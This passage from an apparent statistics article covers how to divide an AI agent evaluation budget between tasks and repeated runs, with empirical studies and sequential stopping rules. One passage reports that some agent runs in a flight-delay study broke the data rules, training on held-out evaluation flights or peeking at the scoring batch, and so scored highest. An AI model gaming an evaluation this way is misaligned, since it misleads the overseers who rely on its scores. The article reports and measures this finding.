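Any number from three to ten is nearly as good as six. This wide range helps because the evaluator has to guess the variances or estimate them from a small pilot study. The costs are also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues, who give the same formula, call it illustrative because real costs differ between tasks and models. For example, a second task that reuses the first one's environment may cost very little.

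### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Pairing removes differences in difficulty from a comparison of two agents, but it does not remove all the variation between tasks. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that when every stimulus in a psychology experiment, such as a word or a photograph of a face, appears in both conditions, the only variation left between stimuli is in the effect of the condition.

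For agents, what remains is the variation in the advantage of one agent over the other. An agent may be better at most tasks but worse at those that involve databases, for example. If the advantage has variance σ_d² across tasks, and the agents have within-task variances σ_w1² and σ_w2², then:

variance of the average difference = σ_d²/J + (σ_w1² + σ_w2²)/(JK)

Suppose two agents' pass probabilities each have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. If the agents attempted separate random tasks, the difference between their pass probabilities would have a standard deviation of about 42 points. If they attempted the same tasks, it might be 15 points, which would mean a correlation of about 0.88 between their pass probabilities.

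Even then, one task is a poor guide. Suppose the better agent's advantage averages 5 points across tasks and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. Zero lies a third of a standard deviation below the average, so the weaker agent does better on about 37 percent of tasks. More runs on such a task make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. If the weaker agent passes 70 percent of the time on the chosen task and the better one 60 percent, an evaluator who makes the 353 runs per agent needed to detect a gap of this size will probably find a significant difference, which is real on that task but the reverse of the average difference across tasks.

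Averaging over more tasks makes this error less likely. With unlimited runs, the weaker agent would still have the higher average score about 15 percent of the time over ten tasks, and about 5 percent of the time over 25. Such variation is common in practice. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that measures the stability of models and reasoning methods, lists interactions between systems and test items among the largest sources of variance in its scores.

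But pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. It removes much of the between-task variance and none of the within-task variance, so noise between runs makes up more of what is left. If the within-task variance is 0.15 for each agent, detecting the 5-point advantage with 80 percent power requires:

| Runs per task for each agent | Tasks needed | Total runs for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,013 | about 1,013 |
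| 5 | about 259 | about 1,295 |
| 10 | about 165 | about 1,650 |
| 20 | about 118 | about 2,360 |
| Unlimited | about 71 | unlimited |

An evaluator with only 165 suitable tasks could detect the advantage by running each task ten times, but would have little chance of detecting it with one run each. An evaluator with 50 tasks could not reach 80 percent power, no matter how many times each task was run. If a new task costs as much as 20 runs, the best plan for this comparison is about 12 runs per agent on each task, twice as many as would be best for measuring a single agent.

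The same reasoning extends to agents whose work has several stages. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways of searching for evidence to answer a question. They could repeat the whole search, or keep the documents it had found and repeat only the final answer. For Q questions, T searches per question and R answers per search, their formula is:

variance = σ_Q²/Q + σ_T²/(QT) + σ_R²/(QTR)

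Repeating the answer reduces only the last term, repeating the search reduces the last two, and adding questions reduces all three. In their measurements, adding questions also gave a lower standard error than repeating the answer, for almost the same number of tokens.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Psychologists debated this problem with words long before anyone raised it about agents. A typical memory experiment gave many people the same short list of words and tested whether the result would hold for other people. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that such a test does not show whether the result would hold for other words. He called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because researchers analyzed the words as if they were the only ones of interest but drew conclusions about language in general. He proposed test statistics that account for both people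 and words.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation among people or among words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. At that rate, a test designed to give false positives 5 percent of the time would give them at least half the time.

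Clark's critics accepted the problem but thought researchers had applied his remedy too widely. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argued that researchers seldom choose their words at random, and that matching the words across conditions, or using each word in every condition, removes much of the bias. Giving two agents the same tasks similarly accounts for differences in task difficulty. But one agent can still be better at only some of the tasks, just as a treatment can help with some words more than others.

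Educational researchers approached the same problem through generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory treats a test score as one of many that the examiner could have collected with other tasks, on other days or with other markers. A first study estimates how much variance tasks, days and markers each contribute. The examiner then uses these estimates to calculate how precise a test would be with different numbers of each. The two-part formula for tasks and runs is one of the theory's simplest cases.

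Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed the scores of 186 pupils who had each done three hands-on science tasks: measuring how well paper towels absorb water, working out the electrical contents of a closed box, and finding out which surroundings sow bugs prefer. Markers could learn to score the work consistently, but pupils' results varied so much between tasks that a reliable measure needed a large number of tasks.

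*Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* describes a later correction by Cronbach and others, who objected in 1997 that pupils usually do each task only once. A poor result may mean that the task does not suit the pupil or that the pupil had a bad day, and a single attempt cannot show which. Likewise, when an agent runs a task only once, a failure may mean that it can never do the task or that the run was unlucky.

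*Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows how a small set of stimuli limits statistical power. When all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants typically raises power towards a maximum below 100 percent, which can be low. Even a very large number of participants may therefore fail to reveal a real effect, contrary to what researchers tend to assume.

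Judd and colleagues illustrate this with a medium-sized effect, 8 or 32 stimuli and up to 4,096 participants, in a design where each condition has its own stimuli. If there are eight stimuli and they account for 30 percent of the variance, the chance of detecting the effect cannot exceed roughly 20 percent, however many participants take part. With 32 stimuli, the maximum is about 70 percent. Similarly, an evaluator comparing the two agents with a 5-point difference on eight shared tasks would detect the difference only about 13 percent of the time, even with unlimited runs.

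Repeating a study with the same stimuli does not help either, because any quirks of those stimuli will affect the new results too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them.

### When the tasks are the whole target

The between-task term belongs in the formula only if the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks. A company that will use an agent for one unchanging job needs only the pass probability on that job. With 100 runs, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 points, compared with 30 when the between-task term is included.

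The same applies to a fixed set of tasks. If a developer has a list of 100 tasks that every new version of an agent must handle, and wants to know only whether the average on this list has changed, σ_b² describes how the tasks differ but adds no uncertainty. The variance of the average is σ_w²/(JK), so more runs can make it as precise as the developer likes.

The standard error therefore depends on which average the evaluator wants to estimate. For ten tasks with ten runs each, it is 3.9 points for the average on those ten tasks and 10.2 points for the average on all tasks of the kind. Many evaluators instead pool the 100 results as if they were independent, which gives 4.9 points and is wrong for both averages. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends the pooled formula for overall accuracy, although it also derives the two-part formula that shows the problem. Keller and colleagues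 avoid it by estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy separately.

It is harder to decide which question applies when people read a benchmark as a measure of general ability, because the tasks in most benchmarks were not chosen at random from a clearly defined population. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the 100 most recent public problems on a programming website, and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a random sample. Even if the only defensible claim is about the benchmark's own tasks, readers who use the score to choose an agent for their own work are generalising beyond those tasks, and leaving out the between-task term hides a risk they are taking. The two-part formula gives them a rough idea of the size of that risk, though it may understate it if their work differs systematically from the benchmark.

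Even a single job may be a population of tasks. An agent that processes invoices every night receives different invoices each time, and some batches will be harder than others. If a company tests the agent by running last Tuesday's batch 1,000 times, it will learn the pass probability for that batch. To learn how often the agent will succeed on future nights, the company needs to test it on batches from many nights.

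## Experiments with identical runs

Theory doesn't determine how large the within-task and between-task variances are for a real agent. Researchers have measured within-task variance by repeating a single task dozens of times, and both variances by running every task in a benchmark several times.

### One task, 52 runs per agent

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one machine-learning task in depth. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the final program on one million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives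 1, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

Three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) combined with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) made six agents. Each agent ran 52 times with the same data, instructions and computing budget. Excluding ten runs that broke the task's rules, every run improved on the starting program, with gains from 0.0007 to 0.055.

The typical standard deviation between runs of one agent was 0.0107. This was larger than the spread between the six agents' averages, which ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a difference of 0.0095. Almost none of the variation came from the scoring. The choice of flights contributed a standard error of about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002.

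Because runs vary so much, comparisons based on only a few runs often pick the wrong agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took every possible set of three runs from each agent and compared the averages of agents that shared a model. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, against 50 percent for a coin toss. Their first round had used three runs for each of six harnesses. On four of the six model services in that round, the gap between the best and worst harness was close to what chance would produce if all the harnesses were equally good.

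The number of runs needed for a reliable comparison follows from the same power formula as for pass rates, with the variance of the score in place of p(1 − p). It comes to about 16 × (standard deviation/difference)² runs for each agent. The study also tested a larger model, GLM-5.3, with another 52 runs per harness, so it gives four comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Runs needed for each side |
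|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The run counts for harnesses are probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the results. Even with 52 runs each, the smallest gap was only about two standard errors.

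In the comparison of models, one run of each would favour the smaller model 28 percent of the time, but with about 150 runs of each, the larger model's advantage was 7.1 standard errors from zero. With the extra runs, the advantage also appeared to depend on the harness, at 0.0152 with pi and 0.0055 with OpenCode. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

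### Rule-breaking, retries and a later year

Ten of the 312 runs in the six-agent comparison, or 3.2 percent, broke the task's data rules. In five, the agent trained its program on labelled flights that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. In the other five, the program based its predictions partly on the other flights in the batch it was scoring. These ten runs included the seven with the highest scores in the comparison. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the agents' averages.

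A study of ten runs would probably have missed this, because at a rate of 3.2 percent, ten runs contain no violation 72 percent of the time. Two of the agents broke no rule in 52 runs, but by the rule of three their true rates could still be almost 6 percent. The researchers searched every program for these two kinds of violation, so they could have missed other kinds.

Someone who only wants a good program needs far fewer runs than someone who wants to rank agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what a team would get by making several attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one that scored best on the evaluation data. The median AUC was 0.7412 with one attempt, 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. Most of the benefit came from avoiding a bad run, as going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

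Retries can also substitute for a better model. The best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473, against 0.7482 for a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices, the three attempts cost about a fifth as much as the single one.

All these scores came from flights in 2006, the same year as the evaluation data that the agents had used to tune their programs. The researchers then retrained the programs and scored them on one million flights from 2007:

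| Result | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Gain from best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Advantage of the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
| Programs worse than the starting program | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |

Two thirds of the average gain disappeared on 2007 flights. Checking this required no new agent runs. Another thousand runs scored on 2006 flights would have measured the 2006 gain more precisely but would not have revealed the drop. The check also weakened the finding about harnesses, because on 2007 flights the gains that pi and OpenCode got from the larger model differed by only 1.3 standard errors.

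The study cannot show how the agents would rank on a different task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka expect similar patterns elsewhere, but not necessarily of the same size. They also accessed the models through other companies' servers, so some of the variation between runs may come from changes on those servers.

### What an average of 60 percent is made of

Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model Devstral-2, in a simple harness called nano-agent, passed 63.5 percent of its runs at a temperature of 0.2. If every task had this pass probability, at least one of five runs would pass on 99 percent of tasks, and all five would pass on 10 percent. The measured figures were 76.2 and 49.1 percent.

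The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Over five runs, the agent passed about 49 percent of tasks every time, failed about 24 percent every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 27 percent.

These figures also imply that about 26 percent of the variance lies within tasks. The overall score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The variance of a score over 500 tasks is σ_w²/500, where σ_w² is the within-task variance, so σ_w² is about 500 × 0.011², or 0.061. Dividing this by the total variance, which is 0.635 × 0.365, or 0.232, gives about 26 percent.

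However, a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be 30 percent lower or 80 percent higher. At temperature 0, the same agent had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which would put 55 percent of the variance within tasks. The difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

The share of tasks with mixed results gives a firmer estimate. For one task, the chance that five runs include both a pass and a failure is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5v(1 − v), where v = p(1 − p). This chance averaged 27.1 percent over all tasks. Since v is never more than 0.25, the factor 1 − v is between 0.75 and 1, so the average of v is between 0.054 and 0.072. The within-task share at a temperature of 0.2 is therefore between 23 and 31 percent, apart from sampling error. The same calculation gives 33 to 44 percent for DeepSWE-preview in its own training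 harness, where it passed 34.4 percent of runs.

### The same pattern in other benchmarks

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, found an even sharper division in coding tasks with a weaker agent, built on Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model. The agent ran eight times on each of 128 tasks, four in each of two sessions. It never solved 83 tasks (65 percent), always solved 10 (8 percent), and had mixed results on 35. The average pass rate was 19.5 percent, so if all the tasks had been equally hard, only about 18 percent would have gone unsolved in all eight runs.

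The agent passed almost as many runs in the second session (97 of 512) as in the first (103 of 512). Nguyen calculates that 34 percent of the variance was between runs of the same task. The agent may still be able to solve some of the 83 tasks it never solved, since a task with a pass probability of 0.1 has a 43 percent chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Two modified versions of the agent, which together ran each task eight times, solved 7 of the 83.

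AI agents built the test system, ran these experiments and wrote the paper. A human approved the use of machines and the release. Nguyen has published the result of every run, so others can check the counts.

The same paper has results nearer to 60 percent. Six configurations of an agent built on a larger Gemma model each attempted 70 tasks once and solved between 37 and 44, or 53 to 63 percent. All six had the same result on 45 of the tasks. If every task had a pass probability of about 0.58, this would happen on only about three tasks. But with one run per configuration, nobody can tell whether the disagreements on the other 25 tasks came from differences between the configurations or from chance.

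*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent received full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Pass@1 was 87.2 percent and pass@5 was 88.0 percent, so four more attempts at each task added 0.8 percentage points.

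Only about 7 percent of the variance in these results was within tasks. In a second set of five runs, with a faster connection between the agent and the desktop, the figure was about 17 percent. Both estimates are rough because the first depends on two tasks and the second on five. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks to reproduce the scores of earlier agents on the full benchmark, so the tasks are not a random sample.

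*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, contains 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A second language model plays the customer or employee who asks for help, and the grader checks the final state of the company's records. Each model ran every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

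Several models averaged close to 60 percent, but their consistency across runs of the same task differed widely. This can be calculated from the standard error across tasks that Li and colleagues give for each model. GPT-6 Astra's standard error was 2.03 points over 507 tasks, so its pass rates on individual tasks had a variance of 507 × 0.0203², or 0.209. Its average pass rate was 58.3 percent, so the total variance of single-run results was 0.583 × 0.417, or 0.243. Each task's pass rate is an average of 20 runs, so its variance still includes one-twentieth of the within-task variance. The difference between the two figures, 0.034, is the other nineteen-twentieths, which makes the within-task variance 0.036, or 15 percent of the total. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with nearly the same average, within-task variance was 53 percent of the total.

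*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured the same division of variance on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, using 64 runs per question for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. For GPT-5, the intraclass correlation was 0.774 on the easiest of three levels and 0.629 on the hardest, so 23 and 37 percent of the variance was within questions. On the hardest level, GPT-4o was right 6.6 percent of the time, and 70 percent of its variance was within questions. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, the correlations ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 across models.

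Some of the variation on GAIA and FRAMES may not come from the agents. A language model graded the answers, and any run longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure, so an inconsistent grader or a slow server would also raise the within-question variance. The simulated customers in Thinkingbox-Bench could also add variation.

The table compares these measurements. Its last column gives the chance that a second run of a randomly chosen task passes if the first run failed. This chance equals the within-task share multiplied by the average pass rate. If all tasks were equally hard, the within-task share would be 100 percent and the chance would equal the average pass rate.

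| Model and tasks | Average pass rate | Runs per task | Share of variance within tasks | Chance of passing after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 87.2% | 5 | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Thinkingbox-Bench | 58.3% | 20 | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5, Thinkingbox-Bench | 66.5% | 20 | 18% | 12% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 10 | 23–31% | 15–20% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 128 coding tasks | 19.5% | 8 | 34% | 7% |
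| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 64 | 37% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Thinkingbox-Bench | 59.2% | 20 | 42% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Thinkingbox-Bench | 61.9% | 20 | 43% | 27% |
| Kimi-K3, Thinkingbox-Bench | 57.4% | 20 | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 64 | 70% | 5% |

An average success rate of 60 percent is therefore a poor guide to any single task. For the agents in the table that average between 57 and 67 percent, a second attempt at a failed task succeeds only 9 to 30 percent of the time, although a reader might expect about 60 percent from the average.

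Tasks with a pass probability near 0.6 are also uncommon. If the pass probabilities follow a beta distribution, about 3 percent of the tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench have a pass probability between 0.5 and 0.7 for GPT-6 Astra, and about 14 percent do for Kimi-K3. This assumption fits Kimi-K3 fairly well. It predicts that the model would pass about 16 percent of tasks in all 20 runs, and the measured figure was 17.6 percent.

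A model with a higher average does not always get more consistent results on each task. GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4 percent on Thinkingbox-Bench, just below Claude Opus 5, but 43 percent of its variance was between runs of the same task, compared with 18 percent for Opus. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5 percent of tasks in all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 51.7 percent, passed 89.4 percent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent every time.

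### How many runs it takes to measure consistency

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends 8 to 16 runs per question to measure the intraclass correlation on structured tasks, and at least 32 on complex ones. These numbers are based on how the estimate settled as runs were added. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight, 0.322 with 16, 0.313 with 32 and 0.304 with 64.

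Most of this fall would occur even if the extra runs added no new information about the agent, because the paper's formula omits the correction for within-task variance. If the true correlation were 0.296, the uncorrected formula would give about 0.35 with eight runs, 0.33 with 16, 0.31 with 32 and 0.30 with 64, which is close to the reported values.

Once an evaluator makes this correction, the number of questions is likely to matter more than the number of runs. The hardest level of GAIA has only 26 questions, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* used a random sample of 50 from FRAMES. With so few questions, the estimate of between-task variance depends heavily on which ones are included, no matter how many times each is run.

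### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

The table gives the standard error each model's average would have had under other plans, calculated from the Thinkingbox-Bench variances. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of similar work.

| Tasks | Runs on each | Total runs | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 9.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.6 points | 3.8 points |
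| 507 | 1 | 507 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 507 | 5 | 2,535 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 507 | 20 | 10,140 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |

With about 500 runs, it is far better to run every task once than to run a few tasks repeatedly. After that, the value of repetition depends on the model. Nineteen more runs per task would reduce the standard error by about 7 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 29 percent for Kimi-K3, and most of Kimi-K3's improvement would come from the first four extra runs.

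The standard error of the average on just these 507 tasks falls from 0.8 points with one run to 0.2 points with 20 runs for GPT-6 Astra, and from 1.6 to 0.4 points for Kimi-K3.

The choice between these two averages can change a conclusion. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.4, a difference of about three standard errors when comparing the models on these exact tasks only. Li and colleagues treat the tasks as a sample from a larger set, which makes the difference less than half a standard error, and they call the two results compatible. Pairing the results task by task would probably make the comparison more precise, but it requires the pass rates on individual tasks.

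Nguyen had the same problem while trying to improve the Gemma 4 E4B agent. In each of three attempts, Nguyen ran the original and several modified versions twice on 48 tasks, then compared the version with the most passes to the original again on new tasks, with four runs per task.

| Attempt | Lead on the first 48 tasks | Lead on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | 6.2 points | −0.35 points |
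| Changed way of editing files | 1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| Added sub-agent | 5.2 points | 4.10 points |

The first test was too small to rank the versions. The original agent had failed 34 of the 48 tasks in all six runs, so nearly all the information came from the other 14. Run-to-run variation alone gave the difference between two versions a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Picking the winner also inflated its lead, because the best of five versions identical to the original would lead it by 2.4 points on average. Nguyen estimates that a useful ranking would take about 830 runs of each version on tasks like these.

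In the third attempt, the modified agent passed 118 of 512 runs on the 128 new tasks, and the original passed 97. This difference was 2.9 standard deviations of the run-to-run variation, so the modified agent is very probably better on those tasks. But much of the gain came from a few software projects, and a test that treated each project as a unit gave a p-value of 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance. Showing that the gain carries over to other projects would require tasks from those projects, because more runs on the same tasks could not settle the question.

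Sometimes an evaluator cannot add tasks. Nguyen was preparing for a competition that scored each agent on 58 hidden tasks and allowed one submission a day. Scores from repeated submissions of unchanged agents, built on the larger Gemma model, had varied by about 1.56 tasks. Detecting a gain of two tasks would therefore take about ten submissions of each version, or twenty days. Only repeated submissions could make the official score more precise, but they were too slow to guide development.

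Evaluators need some repeated runs even when they have plenty of tasks. Nguyen's 512 runs in one session gave a pass rate with a run-to-run standard error of 1.01 points, calculated from the variation between runs of the same task. Without repeated runs, Nguyen would have had to treat all 512 results as independent draws with one common pass probability, which gives a standard error of 1.75 points. An evaluator who relied on that figure would overestimate the number of runs needed for the benchmark score by a factor of about three.

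## Rules for stopping, and how they have performed

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results mean an evaluator should stop and which mean they should continue. Because rules serve different purposes, an evaluator with 12 passes in 20 runs could need about 70 more runs under one rule and well over a thousand more under another.

### Precision targets

The simplest rule is to keep running the task until the estimate is precise enough. For an agent with a 60 percent success rate after 20 runs, the evaluator needs 73 more runs (93 in total) to get within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, or 349 more (369 in total) to get within 5.

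These figures depend on the pass probability, which after 20 runs could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. An evaluator can plan for the worst case, a pass probability of 50 percent, which raises the totals to 97 and 385 runs. The evaluator can also recalculate the interval after each batch and stop once it is narrow enough. The Wilson interval narrows to a width of 20 points after 16 runs for an agent that passes every run, and after 89 for one that passes 60 percent.

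Broadwater used a separate calibration study to choose the number of samples per prompt, then compared the models at fixed depths. The calibration takes some extra runs at the start, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide when to stop as results come in.

A precision target does not depend on what the estimate is for. An operator who needs a pass probability of at least 90 percent can stop after 12 passes in 20 runs, because the upper end of the interval is 78 percent.

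### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for decisions of this kind, originally for quality control. The evaluator names two pass probabilities, p₀, which would be too low, and p₁, which would be good enough. After s passes in n runs, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the results are under each:

likelihood ratio = (p₁/p₀)^s × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − s)

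The evaluator also chooses α, the tolerable chance of accepting p₁ when p₀ is true, and β, the tolerable chance of accepting p₀ when p₁ is true. The evaluator stops and accepts p₁ when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, or stops and accepts p₀ when it falls to β/(1 − α). While the ratio is between these boundaries, the evaluator makes another run.

Suppose a test must choose between pass rates of 0.5 and 0.7, with both error rates set at 5 percent. It stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. The ratio starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. After 12 passes and 8 failures, it is 0.95. Stopping would then require nine passes in a row, six failures in a row, or a longer mixed sequence that clearly favors one of the two rates.

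Wald's approximation for the average length of the test uses the logarithm of the ratio, which rises by 0.336 with each pass and falls by 0.511 with each failure. If the pass probability is 0.7, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.082 per run. The test stops when the logarithm reaches 2.94 or −2.94. In this case 5 percent of tests stop at −2.94, so the average end point is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.082 gives about 32 runs. The same calculation for a pass probability of 0.5 gives about 30.

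A conventional test with the same error rates and a fixed number of runs takes about 62, so Wald's test needs about half as many on average if either named value is correct. If the pass probability is really 0.6, the ratio's rises and falls nearly cancel, and it reaches a boundary only by chance. The test then takes about 50 runs on average, and the two verdicts are almost equally likely. The true averages are slightly higher in all three cases because the last run usually takes the ratio a little past the boundary.

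After 12 passes in 20 runs, the evaluator is back at the starting point. If the pass probability is 0.6, they should expect to need about 50 more runs, for a total of 70, more than the fixed test would have taken. The evaluator's test also has no upper limit on runs. At a pass probability of 0.6, roughly three in ten tests would take more than 62 runs, and more than one in ten would take more than 100.

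### Wald's test in AgentAssay

Developers face a similar decision when they change an agent's instructions, tools or model and want to know whether the agent has become worse. Bhardwaj (2026) applies Wald's test to this problem in *AgentAssay*, and estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. Checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would therefore cost $25,000 to $75,000 per change.

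AgentAssay has a worked example in which the agent should pass 90 percent of the time and a fall to 80 percent would count as a regression. The acceptable rate of false alarms is 5 percent, and the acceptable rate of missed regressions is 10 percent. Bhardwaj states that the test takes about 52 runs on average if the agent still passes 90 percent of the time and about 34 if it has fallen to 80 percent. The second figure is wrong. Wald's approximation gives about 54 in both cases:

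| True pass probability | Average end point of the logarithm | Average change per run | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.99 | −0.0367 | 54 |
| 0.80 | 2.38 | 0.0444 | 54 |

Bhardwaj compares these averages with a fixed test of 109 runs, but the formula cited for that number gives 190. The formula includes a factor of two for comparing two measured pass rates, whereas the example compares one agent with a set standard. A fixed test for that purpose needs about 102 runs. The reduction in runs is therefore a little under half whichever value is true, not the 69 percent Bhardwaj claims for an agent that has become worse.

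Bhardwaj also ran experiments with five models and three scenarios (e-commerce, customer support and code generation), and reports that Wald's test reduced the number of runs by 78 percent in every scenario. A reduction this large is possible if the agents were far from the boundary. In the worked example, an agent that passed every time would finish after 20 runs. The study's 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so they were much simpler than the expensive runs that motivated the method.

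Another of AgentAssay's methods is meant to save runs by starting the likelihood ratio from the results of earlier tests. Bhardwaj argues that the added risk of error stays small if those results come from at most 20 runs. But in the worked example, if the old version passed all 20 runs, the ratio would already be past the boundary for passing, and the new version would pass without being run.

AgentAssay can also compare "behavioural fingerprints", which record details such as the tools an agent used, the number of steps and the cost. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected 86 percent of changes in a case where pass-or-fail results detected none. Each run gives more information this way, but about changes in behaviour. A changed fingerprint does not show that an agent has become worse, because it may switch tools and pass just as often.

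### Checking an ordinary test too often

Wald designed his boundaries for checking the results after every run. An ordinary significance test allows for only one check, after a number of runs fixed in advance. Many evaluators nevertheless check the results after each batch, stop if the difference is significant, and otherwise add another batch.

Each look gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. A pass rate that crosses it by luck would often drift back with more runs, but the evaluator has stopped and never sees this. If the agent's pass probability is exactly the value under test and the looks are evenly spaced, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent has roughly these rates:

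| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain to happen eventually.

In an example in AgentAssay, the agent has to pass at least 85 percent of the time, and the verdict is "inconclusive" while the Wilson interval includes 85 percent. If the agent passes 90 percent of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, but becomes a pass after 200. Bhardwaj proves a limit on false passes for a fixed number of runs, but that limit does not cover an evaluator who keeps adding runs until the verdict changes.

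An evaluator who knows in advance how many times they will check the results can use a stricter threshold at each check. With five checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. To keep 80 percent power, the maximum number of runs has to rise by a little over a fifth, although many studies will stop before reaching that maximum.

### Confidence sequences

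A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95 percent chance that every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can check the results after any run and stop for any reason, without planning the checks in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences to test explanations of how neural networks work internally, but the mathematics applies to any score between 0 and 1, including a pass-or-fail score.

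The simplest version divides the 5 percent chance of error among all possible numbers of runs. The share for n runs is δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded scores is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives the interval:

pass rate ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

After 12 passes in 20 runs, this interval extends from 10 to 100 percent, which is almost useless.

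A more efficient version uses a betting argument. For each candidate value m of the pass probability, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the runs at odds that would be fair if m were correct. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(x − m), where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ is a stake the gambler chooses before the run. If m is correct, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore rule out any value of m for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

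Wald's likelihood ratio equals the money held by one such gambler. With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, a pass multiplies the money by 1.4 and a failure by 0.6, the same factors as in Wald's test of 0.5 against 0.7. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) show in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that a betting test for agent reliability becomes Wald's test exactly when the gambler uses the best stake. In their checks, the false-positive rate never exceeded 4.71 percent for any permitted stake.

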